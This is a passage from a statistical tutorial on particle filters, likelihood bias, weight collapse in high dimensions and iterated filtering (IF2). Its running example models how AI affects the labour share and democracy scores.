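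Let $h_n(x)$ be the density of all the figures after year $n$ if the state in year $n$ is $x$, and set $h_N(x) = 1$. Define

$$Q_n = \hat L_1 \cdots \hat L_{n-1} \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_j w_{n,j}\, h_n(x_{n,j}).$$

This quantity combines the filter's estimates for the past with exact values for the future. Nobody can compute $h_n$ in practice, but the proof only needs it to exist. Resampling selects particle $j$ with probability $w_{n,j}/(J\hat L_n)$. When a particle at $x$ moves forward a year, the expected value of its new weight times $h_{n+1}$ is $h_n(x)$, by the definition of $h_n$. The average in $Q_{n+1}$ therefore has the expected value

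$$\frac{1}{J\hat L_n}\sum_j w_{n,j}\, h_n(x_{n,j}).$$

Multiplying by $\hat L_1 \cdots \hat L_n$ cancels the $\hat L_n$ in the denominator and leaves $Q_n$. So $Q$ stays the same on average from one year to the next. Its expected value in the first year is the exact likelihood, and its value in the last year, $Q_N$, is the filter's estimate. The argument uses only the expected number of copies of each particle, so it also holds for systematic resampling.

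The logarithm of the likelihood estimate is too low on average. If half the runs give 0.5 times the true likelihood and half give 1.5 times, the average estimate is right, but the average logarithm is 0.14 too low. King and Ionides, in *Worked solution to exercise 3.3*, derive a rule by writing the estimate as $(1+\epsilon)L$, where $\epsilon$ has mean zero. Since $\log(1+\epsilon) \approx \epsilon - \epsilon^2/2$ for small errors, the log-likelihood estimate is too low on average by about half its variance.

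In *Bayesian Optimization of Noisy Log-Likelihoods Evaluated by Particle Filters*, Kitagawa (2026) ran a particle filter 100 times on a linear model for which the Kalman filter gives the exact log-likelihood. With 1,000 particles and a process-noise variance of 0.01, the estimate was 0.91 too low on average, and half its variance was 0.70. With 10,000 particles, the shortfall was 0.20 and half the variance was 0.16. The rule that the shortfall is about half the variance is a fair guide, and it improves as the error shrinks.

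### The length of the series and the precision of the figures

Each year's observation adds error to the particle filter's estimate of the log-likelihood. Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved that if the number of observations $N$ and the number of particles $J$ grow in proportion, the total error approaches a normal distribution with mean $-\sigma^2 N/(2J)$ and variance $\sigma^2 N/J$, where $\sigma^2$ depends on the model. A series twice as long therefore needs twice as many particles for the same accuracy, and a 40-year series needs far fewer than a long series from the same model.

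A rough calculation gives $\sigma^2$ for the running example. Suppose the particles' predictions of $E$ are normal with standard deviation $s$, and the measurement noise is normal with standard deviation $\tau$. The relative variance of the average weight, averaged over the figures the model would generate, is then $(s/\tau)^2/J$. For the labour share, $s$ is about 0.9 percentage points, the yearly process noise estimated earlier, and $\tau$ might be 0.3 points, so $(s/\tau)^2$ is 9. If the same ratio holds independently for the democracy score, using both series replaces 9 with $(1+9)^2 - 1 = 99$. Treating the years as independent, 5,000 particles over 40 years give the log-likelihood a variance of about $40 \times 99/5{,}000$, or 0.8, and a standard deviation of 0.9. The run requires only 200,000 simulated one-year steps. King and Ionides needed 5.6 seconds for ten runs of a measles model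 with 10,000 particles each, and the running example is simpler.

The same formula shows why more precise figures require more particles. During a year of free simulation, the particles spread out by about 0.9 points, and only those close to the published figure receive much weight. If $\tau$ were 0.03 points instead of 0.3, the filter would need 100 times as many particles to track $E$ alone, and about 8,000 times as many to track $E$ and $P$ if both figures were that precise. With monthly figures, the particles would spread by only about 0.26 points before the next comparison.

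*Learning of state-space models with highly informative observations* (Svensson, Schön and Lindsten, 2017) adds that the estimates are worst for parameter values that explain the data poorly. A search for the best values has to pass through many of these. It will also reach very small values of $\tau_E$, since 40 years of data are hardly enough to distinguish a small amount of measurement noise from none. The simplest protection is to set a lower limit for $\tau_E$ based on the size of past revisions to the labour share.

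Several other remedies exist for data that really are precise:

- Svensson and colleagues add artificial measurement noise and reduce it in stages as they learn about the parameters.
- *Sequential Monte Carlo with Highly Informative Observations* (2014) weights and resamples the particles between observations, according to how well they are heading towards the next figure. These extra weights cancel by the end of the interval, so they guide the particles without changing the target distribution.
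- Zhumekenov, Beskos and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Filtering for a Class of State-Space Models with Low and Degenerate* *Observational Noise*, treat each figure as a constraint and sample only states and errors that satisfy it. The cost then does not grow as the noise shrinks, but the method needs a formula for the transition density and more hidden quantities than measured ones.
- *Sequential Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Filtering of State-Space Models with Low* (2025) *or Degenerate Observation Noise* replaces the particle filter with Markov chain Monte Carlo at each time step, which Zhumekenov and colleagues consider expensive for problems of moderate size.

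The running example has two hidden quantities and two measured ones, so Zhumekenov and colleagues' method does not apply to it. If both measurements were exact, the example would not need such a method, because the states would be known and the likelihood could be computed directly from the normal distributions of the yearly steps.

### Choosing the number of particles

The error is best checked directly, by running the filter several times with the same parameters and different random numbers, because no formula for it is reliable enough to replace this check. King, Ionides and He ran ten filters with 5,000 particles each on measles reports from the English town of Consett, and the log-likelihoods ranged from −135.3 to −130.7. They averaged the ten likelihoods before taking the logarithm, because the likelihood estimate is unbiased but its logarithm is not. This gave −132.4 with a standard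 error of 0.70. An error of that size matters because a conventional 95% interval for one parameter includes the values whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

The standard error becomes unreliable when the runs vary too much. In simulations by King and Ionides, an interval of two standard errors either side of a ten-run estimate contained the true value 89% of the time when single runs had a standard deviation of 1, but only 75% of the time when it was 5. If none of the ten runs produces one of the rare high likelihoods, the estimate is too low and the standard error too small. It is reasonable to increase the number of particles until single runs have a standard deviation of 1 or less, and then report the combined estimate with its standard error. Particle MCMC uses a different rule for choosing the number of particles.

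Extra computing time is better used for more particles than for more runs. Sherlock, Thiery and Lee (2016), in *Pseudo-marginal Metropolis–Hastings using averages of unbiased estimators*, attribute this to the filter's estimate being a product of averages, one for each time step, so that errors multiply. Averaging ten runs divides the variance of the likelihood estimate by ten, while using ten times as many particles in one run reduces the error in every factor of the product. With the rough figures for the running example, and again treating the years as independent, the relative variance of the estimate from a single run is $(1 + 99/J)^{40} - 1$. This is about 1.2 for a run with 5,000 particles. The average of ten runs with 500 particles each takes the same computing time and has a relative variance of about 140.

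### Numerical integration on a grid

For models with one to four hidden quantities, the analyst can eliminate random error by using a grid of cells instead of particles. For each year, the program spreads the probability across the cells according to the transition density, multiplies each cell's probability by the measurement density of the new observation, and adds up the products. The sum is that year's likelihood term, and dividing the products by it gives the updated distribution.

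*Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (Kitagawa, 2026) compares this method with particle filters on simulated data. The table gives the time for one likelihood evaluation. It also gives the standard deviation of the estimated noise variance across ten searches with different random numbers, as a percentage of the estimate.

| Model | Grid cells | Time with grid | Time with a million particles | Spread of particle estimates |
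|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, linear, 500 figures | 400 | 0.16 s | 137 s | 8% |
| One state, nonlinear, 100 figures | 800 | 0.09 s | 28 s | 0.7% |
| Two states, 100 figures | 10,000 | 0.44 s | 50 s | 1% |
| Four states, 100 figures | 6.25 million | 259 s | 49 s | 6% |

The grid gave a smooth likelihood in every case. With a million particles, the particle filter's likelihood was fairly smooth for the two-state model but still visibly irregular for the four-state model and for the linear model with 500 figures. Using the same random numbers for every parameter value did not fix this, because a tiny change in a parameter can change which particles survive resampling and so make the estimated likelihood jump. These jumps cause problems for standard optimisers, which rely on the slope of the likelihood.

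These results favour the grid for the running example, which has two states and a simple normal transition density for its yearly steps. If 100 cells cover values of $E$ from 0.45 to 0.75, each cell is 0.013 wide on the logit scale, about a third of the estimated yearly process noise of 0.036. A similar grid for $P$ brings the total to 10,000 cells, the same as in Kitagawa's two-state test, with fewer than half as many data points. However, the grid needs finer cells when either kind of noise is small, and Kitagawa found that adding cells stops helping if the range is too narrow.

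Particle filters become more attractive if the model gains several more states, such as culture, AI capability and a separate state for each region, or if it moves in daily steps. An analyst can still test the particle filter on the two-state version, where the grid gives a nearly exact answer. With many measured quantities, however, particle filters may collapse even if each measurement is noisy.

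### Monte Carlo error and lack of data

A parameter estimate can be uncertain because of Monte Carlo error or because there are too few data. Monte Carlo error comes from using a finite number of particles, and more computing reduces it. The uncertainty from limited data remains even when the likelihood is exact.

The exact Kalman filter log-likelihoods in Kitagawa's paper on Bayesian optimisation illustrate the second problem. They were −748.72 for a process-noise variance of 0.010, −748.66 for 0.015 and −750.01 for 0.025. All three are within 1.92 of the maximum, so a 95% interval includes variances that differ by a factor of 2.5, and using more particles would not narrow it.

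The effect of AI in the running example is a more severe case, because only two yearly changes in $E$ carry direct information about $\alpha$. Even if the labour share measured $E$ exactly and every other parameter were known, random yearly changes of 0.9 points would leave a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points for AI's average yearly effect on the labour share. That is three times the average yearly fall in the labour share since 2000.

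Rerunning the filter with different random numbers helps to tell the two problems apart. If the estimate of $\alpha$ changes between runs, the analyst needs more particles or a grid. If the log-likelihood is stable but almost the same over a wide range of $\alpha$, the analyst needs more data. Dealing with the Monte Carlo error first is important because noise can create a peak in a nearly flat likelihood, making it appear to favour one value.

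## When the filter collapses in high dimensions

More countries or more indicators would add information to a short series, but they can also break the particle filter. If a single year brings many independent figures, nearly all the weight falls on one particle, even when every figure is noisy. Statisticians call this weight collapse. Resampling then fills the filter with copies of that one particle, and the estimated likelihood depends on how well a single simulated path happened to fit. (Parameter depletion, in which repeated resampling uses up the distinct parameter values, is a separate problem.)

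### Why one particle takes all the weight

A particle's weight is the product of the densities of all the year's figures, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per figure. If the terms are independent, the variance of this sum across particles grows in proportion to the number of figures. If one country's figures give the log weights a variance of 1, two particles whose log weights are one standard deviation apart have weights that differ by a factor of 2.7. With 20 such countries in one filter, the variance is 20, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the factor is about 87.

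Adding particles helps very little. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, note that with many figures the log weights behave like draws from a normal distribution. The typical gap between the largest and second-largest of $J$ such draws is about $1/\sqrt{2\log J}$ standard deviations. Going from a thousand particles to a million narrows the gap by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the number of figures widens it by the same factor.

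Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated a single update in which each component of the state was normal with variance 1 and was measured separately, with normal noise of variance 1. Although they increased the number of particles from 316 at 10 dimensions to 100,000 at 100 dimensions, the largest weight still moved towards one. With heavy-tailed measurement noise, a bad fit lowers a particle's weight less, which slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. They also proved that the largest weight converges to one if the logarithm of the number of particles grows more slowly than the cube root of the dimension.

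When the states and noise are normal, the requirement is stricter. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the filter collapses unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the dimension. These theorems describe a single update as the dimension goes to infinity, so they don't give the exact number of particles needed for a particular model.

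### Effective dimension

The dimension in these results is an effective dimension, not the number of state variables. A variable that no observation measures, even indirectly, does not affect the weights. For a variable with its own measurement, the effect again depends on the ratio $r = (s/\tau)^2$ of the predictions' variance to that of the measurement noise. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as the sum of these ratios over independent directions of the state. If the sum stays finite, the filter does not collapse, even with infinitely many variables.

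Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues (2008), in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, express the requirement through the variance of the log weights: the number of particles must grow exponentially with this variance. In their simulations, a state with 200 independent components, each measured with noise as large as its own spread, needed at least $10^{11}$ particles. Snyder (2011), in *Particle filters, the "optimal" proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives a formula for the variance. With $d$ independent figures that all have the same ratio $r$, it is on average

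$$v = d\,r\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{2}r\right).$$

In the 200-component case $r = 1$, so $v = 500$. Snyder also gives an approximation for the largest weight when $v$ is large compared with $\log J$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{\max}}\right] \approx 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\log J}{v}}.$$

By this formula, raising the number of particles $J$ from 10,000 to a million at $v = 500$ lowers the largest weight only from about 0.84 to 0.81. To keep the largest weight constant as $v$ increases, $J$ must grow like $e^{v/2}$.

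### One country and twenty

A lognormal approximation turns the variance into an effective share, meaning the effective sample size divided by the number of particles. With many particles, this share is the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. If the log weights are normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, it equals

$$\frac{(e^{m+v/2})^2}{e^{2m+2v}} = e^{-v}.$$

The approximation overstates the loss because a lognormal weight has no upper limit, whereas a particle's actual weight can be no higher than it would be for an exact fit to the data. For 200 components it would give a share of about $10^{-217}$, far too small to be consistent with the $10^{11}$ particles in the simulations. For independent normal predictions and normal noise, the calculation behind the earlier estimate of the filter's error gives an exact formula. The reciprocal of the effective share,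 averaged over the data the model would generate, is $(1+r)^d$.

The table compares the two for countries with two indicators each and $r = 1/3$, which gives each country a log-weight variance of exactly 1. The last column is $1/(1+r)^d$.

| Countries in one filter | Variance of log weights | Share, lognormal | Share, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
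| 10 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 320 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The lognormal column is best read as an illustration, but the exact share also falls exponentially. A filter with 5,000 particles would collapse at 20 countries by either calculation.

The filter handles observations spread over time much more easily than observations that arrive together. If the same 40 figures come from one country over 20 years, the filter resamples after each yearly pair, so the errors of the yearly estimates roughly add. With $J$ particles, the relative variance of the likelihood estimate is then about $16/J$, compared with about $100{,}000/J$ when all 40 figures arrive together.

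Figures that measure the same thing are also fairly harmless. If all 40 figures measured a single hidden quantity, the effective share would be about 7%, because the particles near the right value would fit all of them well. The variance of the log weights would be higher, at 280, but the log weights would be far from normal. The variance predicts collapse well only when many independent quantities contribute similar amounts, and Bickel and colleagues attach a similar condition to their definition of effective dimension. So an analyst could add several measures of one country's labour share without harming the filter much.

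Unusual years make collapse worse. Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us about particle filters*, give the log-weight variance for a particular set of figures. This variance rises with the squared distance between the figures and their predicted values. If all 40 figures in the 20-country example were two standard deviations from their predicted values, the variance would be 73 instead of 20. A pandemic or a financial crisis can move labour shares in many countries at once, even though such a year is practically impossible under a model with independent countries.

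### An ocean model with 100 particles

In *Massively Parallel Implicit Equal-Weights Particle Filter for Ocean Drift Trajectory Forecasting*, Holm, Sætra and van Leeuwen (2019) measured how quickly a standard particle filter collapses in a simplified ocean model. The model tracks the surface height and the flow in two directions in each of 150,000 grid cells. They treated one simulation as the true ocean and took noisy measurements of the current from drifting buoys in it.

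To give the standard filter a fair chance, they first ran a more robust filter for three days on data from all 64 drifters, which left 100 particles close to the true state. They then computed the weights that the standard filter would assign at the next observation for drifter subsets of different sizes, with 50 random subsets of each size. They measured collapse by counting the particles with more than 1% of the total weight, which resampling was certain to keep.

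About nine particles passed this threshold with one drifter, but only two passed with two drifters. When Holm and colleagues increased the assumed error variance tenfold, the filter lasted longer, but at six drifters most of the weight was still on just three particles. The limit of six drifters therefore applies only to the inflated errors, and with the original errors the filter had already collapsed at two. The model has 450,000 state variables, but each drifter supplies only two numbers, so four precise numbers were enough to make a filter with 100 particles collapse.

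### Moving particles towards the next observation

Unlike the bootstrap filter, a guided proposal uses the year's new figures when it moves the particles. The filter can also select the particles to move according to how well they predict the figures, as in the auxiliary particle filter that Fearnhead and Künsch describe. If the proposal draws the new state from a density $q(x_n \mid x_{n-1}, y_n)$, and the particles had equal weights before the move, the corrected weight is

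$$w_n = \frac{f(x_n \mid x_{n-1};\theta)\, f(y_n \mid x_n;\theta)}{q(x_n \mid x_{n-1}, y_n)}.$$

The correction keeps the likelihood estimate unbiased. The "optimal" proposal sets $q$ equal to the exact distribution of the new state given the old state and the new figures. The weight then becomes $f(y_n \mid x_{n-1};\theta)$, which measures only how well last year's state predicted this year's figures. "Optimal" means no other proposal of this kind gives less variable weights in a single step, but the filter can still collapse.

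How much the optimal proposal reduces the log-weight variance depends on the process noise, and without process noise there is no reduction. Snyder found a fivefold reduction in an example where last year's uncertainty and the new process noise contribute equally to the variance of the predictions, and that variance equals the variance of the measurement noise. The required number of particles still grows exponentially, but Snyder expects the method to make particle filters usable for systems with a few tens or hundreds of dimensions.

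The running example should benefit more, because its yearly process noise is large compared with its measurement noise. The earlier rough figures for the labour share were 0.9 percentage points of process noise and 0.3 points of measurement noise, so $r = 9$ for the bootstrap filter. With the optimal proposal, the relevant spread is the uncertainty about last year's state, roughly 0.3 points, and the relevant noise is this year's process and measurement noise combined, about 0.95 points, so $r$ falls to about 0.1. If democracy scores behave in the same way, the average loss factor for 20 countries with two indicators each falls from $10^{40}$ to $1.1^{40}$, or about 45. A filter with 5,000 particles could handle a loss of that size.

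The method is no longer plug-and-play, because the correction requires a formula for the transition density $f(x_n \mid x_{n-1};\theta)$. The running example has such a formula, but its optimal proposal has no simple one because the measurement curves are S-shaped. A normal approximation to the optimal proposal would probably work well, and the weights would correct for the difference.

### Tempering

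Tempering introduces the year's figures gradually. The filter raises the measurement density to a small power, weights and resamples the particles, and repeats this until the powers add up to one. A power of one-fifth cuts the variance of the log weights to one twenty-fifth. For 20 countries with $v = 20$, each of five stages would have a log-weight variance of roughly 0.8 and keep about 45% of the particles under the lognormal approximation.

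The particles must also move between stages. Otherwise the five stages would apply the same total weight to the same particles, and resampling would still leave copies of only a few. The usual solution is to run a few Markov chain Monte Carlo steps, which spread the copies out without changing the distribution they represent. Fearnhead and Künsch point out that these moves are hard to construct when the dynamics have no tractable density, so tempering has much the same limitation as guided proposals. Tempering also multiplies the computing time by the number of stages and moves.

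Bickel and colleagues note that the filter still collapses if tempering stops at a fixed power below one, because the power shrinks the variance by a constant factor while the variance keeps growing with the dimension. Stopping early would also fit a different model, with artificially noisy measurements. Bickel and colleagues conjecture that full tempering would need too many stages in very large systems such as weather models, but a model of a few dozen countries is much smaller.

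### Block filters

If countries do not affect one another, the analyst can run one filter per country and multiply the likelihoods. This works for the running example even if every country has the same parameters and the same index $A$ of reliance on AI, because the model treats $A$ as known. Panel algorithms use this independence. With the rough figures for the running example, 80,000 particles per country would keep the variance of the total log-likelihood for 20 countries over 40 years at about 1. That requires 64 million simulated one-year steps, which is feasible for such a simple model.

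Joint filtering becomes necessary when the hidden states interact, for example if a fall in one country's wages draws investment away from its neighbours. Rebeschini and van Handel (2015), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, analyse a compromise called the block particle filter. It divides the state into blocks, such as groups of closely linked countries, and repeats four steps each year:

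1. Simulate every particle forward with the full model, including the influence of blocks on one another.
2. Weight each block using only that block's figures.
3. Resample each block separately.
4. Combine the resampled blocks into new particles.

A new particle may therefore contain one particle's version of Europe and another's version of Asia. This avoids the search for a single particle that fits every country at once, but it discards the correlation between blocks that the filter had built up. Rebeschini and van Handel prove that, up to a constant, the error for a location at distance $\ell$ from the edge of its block is at most

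$$e^{-\beta_1 \ell} + \frac{e^{\beta_2 K}}{\sqrt{J}},$$

where $K$ is the size of the largest block, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive constants. The first term is a bias from cutting the links, and additional particles do not reduce it. The second is Monte Carlo error, which grows exponentially with the size of a block but not with the size of the whole system. Larger blocks reduce the bias away from their edges and increase the Monte Carlo error.

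The proof assumes that each location interacts directly only with its neighbours and that correlations fade with distance. It also requires the transition and measurement densities to stay between fixed positive bounds, so it does not cover Gaussian noise on an unbounded scale. Rebeschini and van Handel present the result as a proof of concept.

A world economy fits these assumptions less well than a weather map does. Large economies trade directly with most others, so few countries are far from the edge of any block. If each block is one country and countries interact, every country is at an edge, so $\ell$ is zero and the bound on the bias does not shrink. A hidden worldwide level of AI capability would link all the blocks. The bias could still be small if the links are weak, but the analyst would have to check this by simulation. The likelihood estimate is also no longer guaranteed to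 be unbiased, which matters for particle MCMC.

Ensemble Kalman filters avoid collapse by shifting all the particles towards the data instead of weighting them. However, they represent the state's distribution accurately only when it is close to normal (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, 2024).

### Countries and agents in the running example

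The filter does not collapse in the running example with one country. With $r = 9$ for both indicators and normally distributed predictions, 5,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 490 in a median year. In the worst year out of 20, the effective sample size is low, at about 55.

With a joint bootstrap filter, the effective sample size in a median year falls to about 37 for two countries and about 3 for three. The collapse was less severe in the 20-country table because it assumed much noisier figures. A joint model of many countries with these precise indicators therefore needs guided proposals, tempering or blocks, unless the countries are independent and can be filtered separately.

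An agent-based model simulates individual workers, firms and officials. A particle filter can avoid collapse even with a million of these agents if the only data are a national labour share and a democracy score, because each particle is one simulated society and its weight depends on just those two numbers. Collapse becomes likely when the analyst adds separate figures for many regions, occupations or industries, since each can carry independent information. Such detailed data are a main reason for building an agent-based model, but guided proposals and tempering are hardest to use with these models because the simulator has no transition density. Until a block filter proves accurate for the model, the analyst may have to fit a few national totals and keep the detailed figures for checking the result.

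## Maximising the likelihood with iterated filtering

A particle filter estimates the likelihood for one set of parameter values at a time, and the running example has ten unknown parameters. Trying every combination of ten values for each would take ten billion runs of the filter. Standard optimisers need far fewer runs but work poorly with the filter's noisy likelihood. Iterated filtering gives every particle its own parameter values, so a single run explores many sets of values.

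The running example does not need iterated filtering. It has only two hidden states, so the grid that Kitagawa tested gives a smooth likelihood that a standard optimiser can maximise. Iterated filtering becomes useful when the model has more states or exists only as a simulator. The small example can still show how the method behaves on 40 yearly figures, and its result can be checked against the grid's.

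### The steps of IF2

IF2 is the version that Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Inference for dynamic and latent variable models via iterated, perturbed Bayes maps*, proposed. The analyst chooses the number of particles $J$, the number of passes through the data $M$, and a step size for each parameter. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every particle a set of parameter values. In practice all the particles in one search usually start from the same set.
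2. Begin a pass by adding a small random step to each particle's parameters, and draw its initial state using the new values.
3. For each year, add another random step to the parameters and simulate the particle one year ahead with its own values. Weight it by the measurement density of that year's figures, then resample. A particle that survives keeps both its state and its parameters.
4. At the end of the series, discard the states. The surviving parameter values start the next pass.
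5. Reduce the step size and return to step 2, until $M$ passes are complete.

The algorithm outputs a swarm of $J$ parameter sets, and their average can serve as the estimate. With one pass and no random steps in the parameters, the algorithm is the bootstrap filter.

One year of the running example shows how the data affect which parameter values survive. Suppose $E$ is 0.65 and $P$ has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. A particle with $\beta = 0.5$ predicts that the labour share will drop by about 1.1 points next year, while a particle with $\beta = 0$ predicts no change. If the published share falls by 1.1 points, the first particle is on average about twice as likely to survive, given 0.9 points of process noise and 0.3 points of measurement noise. That is weak evidence, and many particles with $\beta = 0$ survive by luck, but small advantages accumulate over many years and many passes.

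*Lesson 4* (King, Ionides and He, 2026) compares iterated filtering to natural selection. The parameters are the genotype, the likelihood is fitness, each observation is a new generation, and the random steps are mutations. In these terms, the steps must shrink because the analyst wants the parameters of a model without mutations.

### Why repeated passes find the maximum

Leave out the random steps for a moment and suppose there are infinitely many particles. One pass then performs a Bayesian update, multiplying the starting distribution $f_0(\theta)$ by the likelihood. The second pass multiplies the result by the same likelihood again, as if a second, identical data set had arrived. After $M$ passes the distribution is

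$$f_M(\theta) \propto f_0(\theta)\, L(\theta)^M.$$

Raising the likelihood to a high power magnifies the differences between parameter values. If two values differ by 0.1 in log-likelihood, one pass multiplies the weight of the better value relative to the other by 1.1, and 100 passes multiply it by about 22,000. The distribution therefore shrinks to a point at the maximum, provided that $f_0$ covers it. Statisticians call this technique data cloning.

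With a finite number of particles, the procedure fails because of parameter depletion. In ten dimensions, 5,000 random starting points are about as dense as a grid with two or three values per parameter, and the swarm soon consists of copies of one of them, probably a poor one. *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization* (2025) calls the direct approach impractical for this reason and says that random steps make it workable. The steps keep supplying new values near those that have fitted the data well. *Mechanistic models for panel data* (2025) credits Kitagawa's 1998 paper with the observation that perturbed parameters drift towards higher likelihood. Kitagawa's method made one pass, whereas IF2 makes repeated passes with ever smaller steps.

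A simple case shows how selection and random steps balance. Take one parameter whose likelihood has the shape of a normal curve with standard deviation $q$, and let the random steps in one pass add up to a standard deviation of $\Delta$. If the swarm is normal with variance $v$, weighting reduces the variance to $vq^2/(v+q^2)$, and the next round of steps adds $\Delta^2$. The variance stops changing when

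$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta^2 + \sqrt{\Delta^4 + 4\Delta^2 q^2}\right),$$

which is close to $\Delta q$ when $\Delta$ is small. Each weighting also multiplies the distance between the swarm's centre and the maximum by $q^2/(v+q^2)$, or roughly $1 - \Delta/q$. So larger steps bring the swarm to the maximum faster but leave it more spread out once it arrives.

The formula also shows that the swarm's final spread depends on the step size, which the analyst chose, and goes to zero as the steps shrink, even if the data contain almost no information about the parameter. A difference of 0.1 in log-likelihood is negligible as evidence, yet after enough passes nearly all the particles will gather at the value with the higher likelihood. The spread therefore doesn't measure uncertainty, and confidence intervals need a separate calculation.

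Ionides and colleagues tested whether giving each particle ten extra quantities causes weight collapse by comparing filters with and without random steps on a cholera model. At the best known parameter values, the steps lowered the average effective sample size by 5%. At a worse set of values, they raised it by 13%, probably because some particles moved towards better parameters. Both changes are small, as expected if collapse depends mainly on how much independent data arrives at once.

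### The gradient in IF1

The first iterated filtering algorithm, now called IF1, also perturbs the parameters, but it keeps one current estimate and uses the particles around it to estimate the slope of the log-likelihood. Suppose the log-likelihood has slope $g$ near the current estimate $\theta$, and the perturbed values have a normal distribution around $\theta$ with variance $v$. Weighting multiplies that distribution by $e^{g(\vartheta - \theta)}$, where $\vartheta$ is a particle's value, and this moves its mean from $\theta$ to $\theta + vg$. Dividing the shift by $v$ gives the slope, and IF1 then moves the estimate a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood.

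Ionides, Bhadra and colleagues (2011), in *Iterated Filtering*, proved that this works for general state-space models as the perturbations shrink. The difficulty is that the mean of $J$ particles has a random error of about $\sqrt{v/J}$, which becomes $1/\sqrt{vJ}$ after dividing by $v$ and so grows as $v$ shrinks. Their proof therefore increases the number of particles from pass to pass. It also relies on conditions that are easiest to satisfy close to a maximum, so in practice the guarantee is local.

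IF2 doesn't compute the slope of the likelihood. This matters when the region of high likelihood is curved, because averaging several parameter sets from that region can produce one with a low likelihood.

### A curved ridge and a cholera model

Ionides and colleagues built a toy problem with this feature, using two parameters and a hidden state that never changes, with components $e^{\theta_1}$ and $\theta_2 e^{\theta_1}$. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the first component and 1 for the second. The data therefore determine the product $\theta_2 e^{\theta_1}$ well but each parameter poorly, and the likelihood forms a narrow, curved ridge along which the product is constant. In their simulated data set, the true values were (1, 1) and the likelihood was highest at (1.20, 0.81). The product is almost the same at both points, 2.72 and 2.69.

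IF1 and IF2 each ran 30 times on the same 100 observations, with 100 particles and 100 passes, from random starting points. None of the IF1 runs came near the maximum, because the algorithm's averaged updates kept moving the estimate off the likelihood ridge. Almost all the IF2 runs ended in the region of highest likelihood.

The running example could have a similar ridge. The speed of its spiral depends on the product $\beta\gamma$, so a strong effect of politics on the economy combined with a weak effect in the other direction can produce the same growth rate as the reverse. Separate figures for $E$ and $P$ should help to tell these cases apart, but perhaps not much with only 40 years of noisy data.

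The harder test was a model of cholera in historic Bengal, with 600 monthly counts of deaths and 23 unknown parameters, five of which described the initial state. Ionides and colleagues ran 100 searches with each algorithm from the same random starting points, using 10,000 particles and 100 passes. IF2 was considerably more effective. In 17 of the 100 pairs, one result was too poor to fit on their plot. That result came from IF1 in 15 pairs and from IF2 in two. The settings had been tuned for IF1 in earlier work, so they are unlikely to have favoured IF2.

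Particle MCMC failed to converge on the same model. Ionides and colleagues ran 100 chains, all started at the best known parameter values, and after about 30 hours each the chains were still drifting apart. One chain simulated 18 billion monthly steps, against 600 million for one IF2 search. The comparison is not quite fair, because particle MCMC must estimate the whole posterior distribution while IF2 only searches for the maximum of the likelihood. They also concede that better tuning might have helped.

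These results show that IF2 can search a difficult likelihood with many parameters, but not that 40 yearly figures would give a useful answer. The cholera data had 26 figures for each unknown, whereas the running example has eight. IF2 may well find the maximum with so few, but very different parameter values could fit almost equally well.

### What the theorems guarantee

The 2015 theorems cover a simplified IF2 whose random steps stay the same size. For any step size, Ionides and colleagues prove that the swarm converges to the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, and that the error from using $J$ particles is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{J}$. They also prove that this distribution concentrates where the likelihood is highest as the step size approaches zero.

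The proofs assume, among other things, that the measurement density stays between two positive bounds. Normal measurement noise around an unbounded state violates this assumption. The running example satisfies the assumption if the analyst keeps $\tau_E$ and $\tau_P$ within fixed positive limits, because $E$ and $P$ always lie between 0 and 1.

In practice the steps shrink during the search, which the 2015 theorems do not cover. Ionides and colleagues argued that this hardly matters, since any real search stops before the steps reach zero. Chen, Gerber and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organizing State-Space Models with Artificial Dynamics*, found the existing guarantees unconvincing and proved convergence for shrinking steps. They treat the passes as one endless series that repeats the same 40 years. Learning the parameters of that series as it arrives is equivalent to maximising the likelihood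 of the original data.

Their first result assumes exact filtering and shows that the mean of the parameter distribution converges to the maximum likelihood estimate. The steps may shrink as slowly as the analyst likes, as long as the slower schedules include occasional steps from a distribution with heavier tails. (In their experiments this requirement made no noticeable difference.) For a real filter with $J$ particles, they prove that after $t$ observations, counted over all passes, the expected error is at most

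$$\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{J}} + \epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ goes to zero. Nobody knows how fast $C_t$ grows. Chen and colleagues point out that a bound of the same form holds for a filter with no random steps at all, which performs badly. They conjecture that $C_t$ stays bounded if the steps shrink slowly enough.

Neither set of theorems specifies how many particles or passes to use. Both hold the data fixed and describe what happens as the computing increases, so they don't address the effects of a small sample. They apply to a 40-year series as much as to a 600-month one, but the search converges to the parameter values that maximise the likelihood for those particular 40 years, which can be far from the true values.

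### Scales and timing of the random steps

A standard deviation can't be negative, so the steps need a scale that keeps it above zero. King, Ionides and Nguyen explain on pomp's *Iterated filtering* manual page that the software adds the steps after transforming the parameters. The usual transformations are logarithms for positive quantities and logits for quantities between 0 and 1. The table applies them to the running example.

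| Unknown | Scale of the random steps | When to perturb |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, $\gamma$ | Original | Every year |
| $\alpha$ | Original | Only in years that AI could affect |
| $\rho$ | Logit | Every year |
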